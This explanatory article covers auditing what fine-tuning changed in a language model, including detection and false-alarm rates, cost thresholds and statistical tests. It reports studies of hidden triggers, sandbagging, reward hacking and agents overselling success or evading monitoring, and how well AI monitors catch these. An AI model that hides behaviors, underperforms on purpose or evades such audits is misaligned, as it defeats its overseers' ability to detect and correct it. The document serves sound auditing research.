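# Missed changes and false alarms when auditing what fine-tuning changed in a model

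## What an audit of fine-tuning has to decide

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a language model that has already gone through a much larger round of training and trains it further on a comparatively small set of examples. This adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) until its answers resemble the examples. Companies do this to give a general-purpose model a tone of voice, a specialism or a set of house rules. Some update every weight, while others use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank matrix to them. Both methods leave the developer with a before model and an after model, but the developer usually knows only what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

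An audit compares the model before and after fine-tuning and judges what changed besides what was intended. Researchers call the part of this work that looks inside the models "model diffing". In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) define it as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. They expect these changes to be limited in scope and easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training.

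Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a general chat model on its customer-service conversations, with the replies rewritten to sound friendlier. The fine-tuned model is friendlier, but it may also have started to agree with customers' false claims, such as that the warranty covers water damage. Or it may misbehave only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger.

Both worries have some experimental support. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on real conversations whose replies they had rewritten in a warmer style. The rate of wrong answers to factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. Scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic barely changed, except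 in the smallest model. To study triggers, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a model to overlook logical flaws in the user's reasoning only when its standing instructions implied that nobody would review the replies.

### The evidence an auditor can collect

The most direct evidence is how the original and fine-tuned models answer the same prompts. This comparison can miss changes because, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, standard tests detect only the capabilities and dispositions their designers had in mind.

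Before a model produces a word, it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which a formula converts into a probability. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's on ordinary web text. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher logit than the original model does in passages unrelated to baking, even if the word never appears in its answers.

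An auditor who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other. The result is exact and requires no prompts, but a table of billions of small differences doesn't show what any of them does.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input. The activation difference is the model's activation after fine-tuning minus its activation before fine-tuning, on the same input. An auditor can also steer the model, which means adding a direction to its activations, and see what behavior results.

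Learned dictionaries are designed to make a model's activations readable. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, or latents, each meant to stand for one concept. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, so the auditor can look for latents that only the fine-tuned model seems to use.

### Changed by how much, and at what level

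Fine-tuning always changes some of a model's weights, so "nothing changed" is never literally true. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how many weights stayed exactly the same in a range of published models. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights were unchanged. After reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, 36% to 92% were unchanged. The model at the top of that range has about 30 billion weights, so roughly 2.5 billion of them still changed. Some weights also appear unchanged because of rounding. The number format in which developers store the weights is too coarse to register very small updates, and when Zhu and colleagues trained with larger steps, most of the previously unchanged weights changed.

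An auditor can defend the narrower claim that no change above a stated size occurred. The auditor has to fix that size, the smallest change that matters, before testing, since an auditor who picks it afterwards can pick the verdict too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set such limits for an exercise in which one team hid deliberately underperforming models among benign ones. A benign model could score at most five points below the model it came from on any test in the game, while an underperforming one had to gain at least ten points on some test when given a secret password. These rules left a gap between the two groups. A real fine-tune can fall in that gap, for example with a drop of seven points, so the auditor needs a rule for such cases.

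The retailer might settle on a rise of five percentage points in how often the model agrees with a false claim. A trigger makes this harder because the size of the change depends on which inputs the auditor averages over, so the auditor has to state those inputs along with the size. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the after model misbehaves every time it appears, the rate of misbehavior rises by up to 0.01 percentage points across all conversations and by up to 100 points across those with the trigger.

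An audit also has to decide whether to look for changes in weights, internal representations or behavior. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which alters internal representations, but this may or may not alter behavior. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained a dictionary on activation differences alone. The dictionary left out 18% of the variation in those differences. Yet when they added its reconstruction to the before model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the after model, they closed 88% of the gap between the two models' output probabilities. They take this as a hint that some of the activation difference is noise with no bearing on behavior. It is only a hint, because the part the dictionary left out closed 30% of the gap when they tried it by itself.

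Behavior also has more than one dimension. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. Accuracy barely changed. The best of fifteen fine-tuned versions scored 76.5 on their Greek test, compared with 77.2 for the model before fine-tuning. But the language of reasoning changed almost completely. Before fine-tuning, the models did not reason in Greek in any of 1,000 traces, while the released fine-tuned models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. An audit that measured only accuracy would have missed this change.

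### The two errors

Once the auditor has fixed the size, the inputs and the level, verdict and truth can combine in four ways.

| | An important change occurred | No important change occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor reports an important new behavior | Correct detection | False alarm |
| Auditor reports that nothing important changed | Missed change | Correct clearance |

A method's detection rate is the share of the left-hand column it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of the right-hand column it flags. To judge how far to trust a particular verdict, the retailer needs both rates and the base rate, which is the share of audited models that contain an important change. If the audit misses a change, customers get a chatbot that confirms refunds they are not owed. A false alarm holds back a sound model and sends people looking for a fault that does not exist.

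### How false alarms arise

An auditor can compare a model with itself and still find a difference. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services return varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always takes the most probable token. In the company's test, which *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* summarizes, 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 distinct outputs. The replies matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, because the server handles requests in batches of varying size and the batch size affects how the arithmetic rounds. So if the before and after models word a refund policy differently, that is not enough to show that fine-tuning changed the model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), what a crosscoder finds depends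 on its training objective as well as on the two models, so an apparent difference can come partly from how the crosscoder was trained.

In other cases, the internal difference is real but doesn't affect behavior. The retailer's fine-tuned model might represent apologies more strongly but apologize exactly as often as before. Reporting this as a new behavior would be a false alarm. But a dormant trigger also leaves the answers to ordinary prompts unchanged, so an auditor who dismisses every internal difference without a visible effect will eventually dismiss a trigger.

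An audit also has to decide whether a behavior is new or was already present in the before model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) summarizes earlier research as finding that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing capabilities and seldom creates new ones. Minder and colleagues think the evidence for this is still inconclusive, but their own results support it: most of the latents that a standard crosscoder assigned to the after model alone were also present in the before model. Sycophancy can also predate fine-tuning. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the original models also made more mistakes when users stated false beliefs. An auditor who tests only the retailer's after model, and finds that it agrees that the warranty covers water damage, therefore cannot yet blame the fine-tuning. If the before model also agreed with false claims, the auditor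 could be correct to report that the after model does so eleven points more often, but reporting that it learned to do so would be a false alarm.

Some audits settle this question by assumption. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, assume the model was harmless before fine-tuning and look only for what fine-tuning introduced. This assumption is reasonable for a company that has already tested its own model, but less so for a retailer that downloaded a model.

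Finally, an auditor can correctly detect that a model changed but misidentify the change. Egler and colleagues tested their AI auditor on a model fine-tuned on number sequences that a misaligned model had written, a dataset with no visible sign of harm. When the auditor flagged this model, it had often focused on phrases in the prompts such as "just the numbers", treated them as a possible trick for getting around the safety rules, and used them to draw out harmful replies. Egler and colleagues consider this explanation not too far from the real mechanism, and a yes-or-no score counts it as a detection. The same score would also count a worse mistake as a success. If the retailer's auditor reports that the model has become curt with complainers, when it has actually begun to agree with their false claims, the report contains a false alarm about one behavior and misses a change in another.

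### Cases with a known answer

To measure how often a method goes wrong, researchers need models for which they already know what fine-tuning changed. To test for missed changes, they build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest such collection among recent audit benchmarks, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or invented citations. An AI investigator examines each model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. Researchers also need to check each organism against the model before fine-tuning. Kane and colleagues, who tried their method on seven AuditBench models, first filtered the candidates by how clearly each showed its hidden behavior compared with the model before fine-tuning.

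Every model in AuditBench contains a planted behavior, so the benchmark can measure detection but not false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether language models notice interference with their own computation, notes that a detector that always reports "something changed" has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1, and so provides no information. It therefore includes sham runs with no interference. An audit similarly needs null pairs, which are pairs of models known not to differ in any important way.

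The simplest null pair is one model tested twice. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave one model the same 440 unsafe requests five times and found that the results varied enough for a lucky or unlucky run to change a researcher's conclusion. But this kind of pair can't be used to check a comparison of weights, because the weight difference is exactly zero.

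A second option is to repeat the fine-tuning with a different random seed, which changes, for example, the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues saw, the same data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got accuracy scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three seeds. Whether such models form a null pair depends on the claim under test. The model that scored 68.7 also ignored the requested answer format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so it is a worse model. The retailer can use a seed comparison to estimate how much chance could contribute to the difference between two training recipes, but not to excuse the particular model it is about to deploy.

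Harmless fine-tuning comes closer to what the retailer needs. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers made it slightly more harmful, but far less so than fine-tuning it on human-written ones. Ibrahim and colleagues reused their fine-tuning conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, and the resulting changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. A 13-point improvement is too large to count as "no important difference", so a candidate null pair has to pass its own check against the smallest change that matters.

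Few experiments include both altered and benign models. Taylor and colleagues used both, and in the first phase their auditors classified one model in five correctly and flagged all three benign ones. Kane and colleagues gave each of five model organisms a matching control that lacked the hidden behavior. They tried ten ways of eliciting the behavior, such as supplying the opening words of a reply or casting the model as another character, and collected 100 replies per model for each method. The bad behavior appeared, but at rates that did not distinguish the organisms from the controls, so the replies would have looked like a detection if only the organisms had been tested.

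## How the costs of the two errors fix a threshold

An auditor can use model organisms and null pairs to measure how often a method makes each error. How much evidence should be enough to hold back a model depends on these rates and on what each error costs. The two errors often cost different people different amounts.

### Who pays for each error

A missed change first harms the people who use the model, such as the retailer's customers. The retailer then receives complaints and loses business. With a more capable model, a missed change may harm people who have never used it. For example, if fine-tuning has removed the model's tendency to refuse to help with cyberattacks, the people attacked are harmed. These people can rarely check the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

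A wrong clearance also damages later audits. Developers often fine-tune in rounds, so the after model of one audit becomes the before model of the next. If the retailer's chatbot learned to agree with false claims in the first round and the auditor missed it, both models in the second audit will agree with false claims, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. Some tools, such as activation oracles, also depend on a clean starting point. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to MINT's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues found that these oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model. They tested a worst case, in which the hidden quirks were fully expressed, and left open whether an oracle trained on an early version of a model can still audit a later one.

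The same missed change does more harm in an open release than in a model that a company runs on its own servers. The company can switch its model off, but a developer who has published the weights cannot recall the copies, so some of the harm is permanent.

Most false alarms harm the developer by delaying a release and sometimes causing needless retraining. Retraining also produces a new model, which needs its own audit. On a fine-tuning service, false alarms also harm customers, because an honest business can lose the model it ordered and be suspected of being an attacker. Egler and colleagues therefore require that their audit not disrupt legitimate customers, except those whose fine-tuning makes a model harmful by accident.

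False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent that searched broadly for bad behavior found seven of ten planted behaviors but produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a human had to read.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

The best recent figures on this come from audits of agent logs, the records that AI agents leave of their work. *MALT* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains 10,919 such logs from software and research tasks. METR had people review 2,690 of them, and 1,676 showed a problem behavior while 1,014 were benign. The main problem behaviors were reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which it underperforms on purpose. METR's best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad logs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. METR judged this useful for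 anyone able to check some false positives by hand.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Catching more real problems meant sifting through more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they could test are not a feasible choice where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behavior is.

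The burden on reviewers depends heavily on how common bad logs are. Suppose an auditor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate reads 10,000 logs, of which 2% are bad. It flags 160 of the 200 bad logs and 490 good ones, so about three out of four alarms are false. If only 0.1% of the logs are bad, it flags eight bad logs and about 500 good ones. A reviewer who has just opened sixty harmless logs in a row is likely to skim the next one, so false alarms start to cause missed changes.

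Base rates can differ this much in practice. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 coding sessions for severe cases of overselling success and evading monitoring. Each behavior appeared in just under 2% of sessions in a public dataset. In coding traffic from Zhang's own organization, Transluce, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

False alarms do less harm to an estimate of how common a behavior is, because the auditor can subtract them. If the auditor flags a share s of all logs, then

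base rate = (s − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

With the rates above, flagging 6.5% of logs implies a base rate of 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. This estimate becomes unreliable when bad logs are very rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the auditor would flag 5.08% of logs, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the assumed 5% false-alarm rate would shift the estimate by more than the base rate itself.

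Log audits can be expensive even when AI reads the logs. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a hack by a swarm of AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and still warned that its analysis agents might have made errors it had not caught.

### The decision rule

Suppose an auditor has finished testing a model and puts the probability of an important change at q. Let C_alarm be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed change. Flagging the model has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_alarm, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − q. Clearing it has an expected cost of q × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

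q × C_miss > (1 − q) × C_alarm,

which rearranges to

q > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss).

The threshold follows from the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost. If a missed change costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/51, or about 2%, probability of a change. The auditor should then hold back a model that is 97% likely to be fine, because the remaining 3% is above the threshold.

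Banks reason the same way about card payments. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. If it approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2.1%.

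The probability q depends both on the test results and on how common important changes were to begin with. Bayes' rule separates the two:

q / (1 − q) = likelihood ratio × p / (1 − p).

Here p is the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if an important change occurred, divided by the probability of seeing it if none did. Combining this with the threshold gives an equivalent rule, which is to flag the model when

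likelihood ratio > (C_alarm / C_miss) × (1 − p) / p.

If one model in 1,000 contains an important change and the cost ratio is still 50, the right-hand side is 999 / 50, or about 20. So a changed model has to be about 20 times as likely as an unchanged one to produce the evidence.

When an auditor knows only that a method flagged the model, the likelihood ratio is the method's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate. Egler and colleagues' AI auditor detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false-alarm rate, so a flag from it has a ratio of about 56, which is high enough to meet the threshold. A method with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a ratio of 16, which is too low.

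If important changes are common enough, the auditor should hold back a model unless the evidence counts clearly against a change. At a base rate of 5%, for example, the likelihood ratio required to hold back a model falls to 0.38. A clean result from Egler and colleagues' auditor has a likelihood ratio of 0.438 / 0.99, or 0.44. This is above 0.38, so even a model that passed would not qualify for release.

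### Getting the inputs right

An auditor can easily put the wrong costs into this formula. Elkan's example is the published cost table for a well-known dataset of loan applicants, which assigns a bank a cost of 1 for rejecting a good customer and 0 for rejecting a bad one. The bank's cash flow is the same in both cases, because it makes no loan. The table includes lost profit as a cost in one place and leaves it out in another.

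An audit can go wrong in the same way. Suppose holding back the retailer's model costs $20,000 whether or not the alarm is correct, and releasing a changed model does $30,000 of damage. Catching the change would also cost $20,000, so missing it costs only $10,000 more than catching it. C_alarm is therefore 20,000 and C_miss is 10,000, which gives a threshold of 20,000 / (20,000 + 10,000), or 67%. Setting C_miss at the full 30,000 would wrongly lower the threshold to 40%.

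Benchmark base rates can also differ from those in practice. Of the 13 fine-tuned models in Egler and colleagues' test set, eight were harmful, and no provider expects that share among its customers. METR likewise warns that the share of bad logs in its collection is not a meaningful estimate of how often such behavior occurs. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. Suppose a score corresponds to a 90% chance of an important change in a benchmark where half the models have one. By Elkan's formula, where only one model in 1,000 has an important change, the same score corresponds to a 0.9% chance, which is below the 2% threshold.

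The auditor also needs real probabilities. Egler and colleagues' auditor gives each model a risk score from 0 to 10, but a score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of harm. Elkan discusses a similar problem with simple statistical classifiers that rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The remedy is to find by experiment which score corresponds to the desired threshold.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

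In the 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed an approach that doesn't require knowing the costs of the two errors or the base rate. The auditor chooses the highest false-alarm rate they will tolerate, say 1%, and then looks for the test with the highest detection rate within that limit.

Neyman and Pearson proved that the best such test flags a model when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff. Each possible test result that the auditor decides to flag adds to both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The auditor gets the highest detection rate by flagging the results with the highest likelihood ratios first and stopping when the false-alarm rate reaches its allowed limit.

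The cost-based rule also flags models whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff, so the two approaches differ only in how the auditor sets that cutoff. An auditor who fixes a false-alarm rate has therefore also accepted a cost ratio, perhaps without realizing it. A cutoff of 20 makes sense at a cost ratio of 50 if one model in 1,000 contains an important change, but only at a ratio of about 5 if one in 100 does.

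The cost-based rule suits an auditor with decent estimates of the costs and the base rate. A retailer that has fine-tuned dozens of chatbots and kept records of complaints may have them. If the auditor would have to guess, a fixed false-alarm rate is easier to defend, because the auditor can measure it on harmless fine-tunes without knowing anything about harmful ones.

This advantage matters most against an adversary. Elkan's conversion formula assumes that only the base rate has shifted and that changed models look the same as before. An attacker who studies the audit and designs a fine-tune to get a low risk score breaks this assumption. A threshold set to fix the false-alarm rate will still hold that rate as long as honest customers keep submitting the same kinds of data, but its detection rate may fall sharply.

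An auditor who knows the costs but not the base rate can also prepare for the worst case by choosing the cutoff at which the false-alarm rate times C_alarm equals the missed-change rate times C_miss. The expected cost is then the same whatever the base rate. If a missed change costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, an auditor who accepts a 10% false-alarm rate can miss only 0.2% of changes. Hall and Thompson's auditors missed around 20% of sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate, so an auditor with similar accuracy would have to flag a very large share of sound models to reach that balance.

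### Which error should dominate

The case for tolerating many false alarms is strongest before the release of a powerful model, because a developer makes few such releases and each one can do great and lasting harm. Suppose a developer audits four models a year with a method that raises a false alarm on half of all sound models. If all four are sound, the audits will delay about two of them for a closer look, perhaps by a couple of weeks each. Those delays are worth accepting if the alternative is a real chance of releasing a model that sabotages its users' work. Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit for sabotage in a blind trial with three models deliberately trained to sabotage and two benign ones.

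The delay hurts the developer, though, and its customers too. Flags also become weak evidence when false alarms are common. If a method flags half of all sound models, a flag can have a likelihood ratio of at most 2, and managers who notice this will start to overrule the method. It is still worth using if it catches nearly every changed model, because then a clean result is strong evidence that the model is sound. But a flag should lead only to a more careful examination, not to a canceled release.

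Suppose a fine-tuning provider handles 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious, and its audit has the 56.2% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate that Egler and colleagues report. The audit will flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 honest ones. If the provider refuses every flagged job, it turns away about 18 honest customers for each attack it stops. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 18 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Many attacks would do that much harm, but a fine-tune that makes a model slightly ruder would not.

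The provider must also consider that attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, an attacker who submitted five jobs would get at least one through 94% of the time. The provider could close an account after the first alarm, but an honest customer would then lose the whole account to a false alarm instead of a single job. It would be better to have a person review the hundred or so flagged jobs before refusing any of them. A false alarm then does much less harm, so the provider can flag more jobs.

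Both positions follow from the same rule. The developer of a powerful model has a high cost ratio and few models to check, while the provider has a low base rate and many honest customers whom a wrongful refusal would harm.

### Whether the threshold is a value judgment

Someone has to decide whether a missed change is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, because this arithmetic doesn't show it. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether the person who weighs the evidence should make that decision. The argument that they should is called the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

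Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Someone using the Neyman-Pearson approach still has to choose the false-alarm rate, and Rudner quotes Neyman as writing that the question of which error is more important to avoid "is a subjective matter".

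In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of the toxic chemical dioxin. Scientists also risk consequential errors when they choose a method or classify an ambiguous tissue sample. Her later chapter *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* traces the point to philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s, who noticed that values enter even into the justification of scientific claims. Auditors make similar choices when they set the smallest change that matters and select the prompts and null pairs. An auditor who counts a borderline reply as harmless makes a missed change slightly more likely.

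The best-known reply, Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), denies that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should instead assign probabilities, which other people can combine with their own values. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single threshold could suit them all. This applies well to audits, since a retailer, a hospital and a regulator might all read the same report on a model and reasonably want different thresholds. An auditor who reports only "nothing important changed" has chosen a single threshold for all of these readers.

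Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and so has made the same kind of judgment. Jeffrey's supporters can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they cannot avoid value judgments in practice.

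An auditor should follow Jeffrey's advice and report the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and, where possible, the likelihood ratio, so that readers can apply their own costs. But this removes only the last value judgment, not those made in choosing the prompts, the null pairs and the smallest change that matters. Someone, usually the developer, also still has to decide whether to release the model. The developer bears the full cost of a false alarm but only part of the harm from a missed change, so it has a reason to set the threshold too high. If it has to state its cost ratio before the audit, the people who would bear the rest of that harm can at least see and dispute it.

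## Behavioral tests on fixed sets of questions

An auditor can put the same questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, score every answer and compare the totals. This works on any model that accepts prompts, with no access to the weights. The retailer's auditor might write 400 messages in which a customer says something false about a warranty or a refund, and count how often each model agrees.

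Kaplan (2026) ran an unusually careful test of this kind in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, and then asked the models about other topics. One set of 30 questions, each worded six ways, tested for self-interest by checking whether the model would decline resources or access its task did not require. Another language model labeled the replies.

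Kaplan first compared each model with itself, using two separate rounds of answers. The self-interest scores differed significantly in two of these 40 null pairs. That is the number expected by chance, since a difference is significant at the 5% level if two identical models would show one that large less than 5% of the time. Running the same model on different servers shifted its score by up to three points, so an auditor should run both models on the same server.

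The choice of reference model also affects which changes an audit detects. Kaplan mostly compared his harmful fine-tunes with a copy of the original model fine-tuned on correct medical advice, because this isolates the effect of the harmful answers. But in one setting, the copy's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original model's. An auditor who used only the copy as a reference would miss this drop.

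### Rare changes and small tests

Suppose the auditor asks the after model 330 questions and gets no bad answers. If the model gives bad answers at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the auditor can be 95% confident only that

r < 3 / n.

With 330 questions, the bound is 0.9%. If the chatbot handles a million conversations a year, up to 9,000 of them could still go wrong.

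By the same rule, an auditor needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 answers. With 330 answers, the chance is about 3%.

Even 30,000 answers help only if the questions resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. If the bad behavior depends on a trigger, such as a particular product code, and no question contains that code, the auditor will miss the behavior however many answers they collect. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarked methods that search for triggers and found that some could flag a tampered model but none could reliably bring out the hidden behavior.

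Comparing two models usually takes more answers than looking for a first bad one, because chance affects both scores. Statisticians call the detection rate for a change of a given size the power of a test. To detect a rise from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, the auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers from each model. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is about 2,300. With 330 answers per model, the auditor would miss this doubling about four times in five. Studies of misaligned fine-tunes often report even smaller changes. Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 answers per model.

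These figures assume that the answers are independent, but answers to six wordings of one question are not. In Kaplan's data, the overlap between wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found a similar problem in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Ignoring this grouping gave a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) that was a third of the correct value. Kaplan mentions a well-known test for misaligned fine-tunes that has only eight questions. Even thousands of answers to those eight would give little information about how a model would answer other questions.

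### What a finding of "no difference" can support

A small test will often show no significant difference whether or not the model changed. Suppose the before model agrees with 40 of the auditor's 400 false claims (10%) and the after model agrees with 48 (12%). If the auditor treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from −2.3 to 6.3 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant. But it also includes a rise of six points, and the retailer chose five as the smallest change that matters, so the auditor can't yet report that nothing important changed.

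In equivalence testing, the auditor starts by assuming that an important change occurred, rather than no change, and clears the model only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The usual version, called two one-sided tests, uses one test to check that the change is below +5 points and another to check that it is above −5 points, each at the 5% level. A model passes both tests exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5. The retailer's model fails because its interval runs from −1.6 to 5.6. An auditor who worries only about a rise can skip the second test, but the model would still fail the first.

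The auditor may be able to resolve this without new data by pairing the two models' answers to each question. Suppose both models agreed with the same 32 false claims, the before model alone agreed with 8 others, and the after model alone agreed with 16 others. The totals are still 40 and 48, but the models differ on only 24 questions. The standard error of the paired differences is 1.2 points, and the 90% interval runs from about 0 to 4 points. The auditor can then report that any rise is below five points.

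Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out in the totals. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) studies compressed rather than fine-tuned models, and describes one that newly failed 4.8% of the items on a categorization task and newly passed 3.8%. Its score fell by only one percentage point, but just 78% of the categories it chose matched the original model's.

To plan a paired test, an auditor can use Miller's formula for the number of questions:

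n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here z₁ and z₂ are still 1.96 and 0.84, and δ is the smallest difference the auditor wants to detect. ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure the randomness in each model's answers, and K is the number of times each model answers each question. In Miller's example, where the answers have no randomness, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions. Repeating questions reduces only the σ² terms. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

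The choice of test determines which error the auditor controls. A significance test limits false alarms to 5%, but its rate of missed changes depends on how many questions the auditor asks. An equivalence test limits missed changes, giving at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true change is at least as large as the smallest that matters. With too few questions, a significance test will pass most changed models, while an equivalence test will fail most sound ones. An auditor who considers a missed change much worse than a false alarm should therefore prefer the equivalence test. With thousands of questions, a model can show a statistically significant rise and still pass the equivalence test, because the rise is real but too small to matter.

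Even a sound equivalence result covers only the settings the auditor tested. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. On the self-interest questions with reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers scored within three points of the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. The share of harmful answers to new medical questions was 2% with reasoning on and 42% with it off. In another experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change in self-interest.

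A retailer that tested its chatbot with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, could therefore deploy a badly changed model that had passed its audit. Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models with reasoning on and off. His result comes from one small model, and he leaves open whether reasoning hides changes as completely in larger ones.

### Testing many traits

An auditor might check many traits besides agreement with false claims. Suppose the auditor tests fifty traits at the 5% level and fine-tuning has affected none of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the auditor has about a 92% chance of at least one and should expect two or three on average. If the traits overlap, the false alarms will be concentrated in fewer audits, but the average number per audit will be the same.

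The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 traits each difference has to be significant at the 0.1% level. Holm's method is slightly less strict. The auditor calculates each trait's p-value, the probability that two identical models would differ by at least as much on that trait. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/50, the next below 0.05/49, and so on until one fails. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

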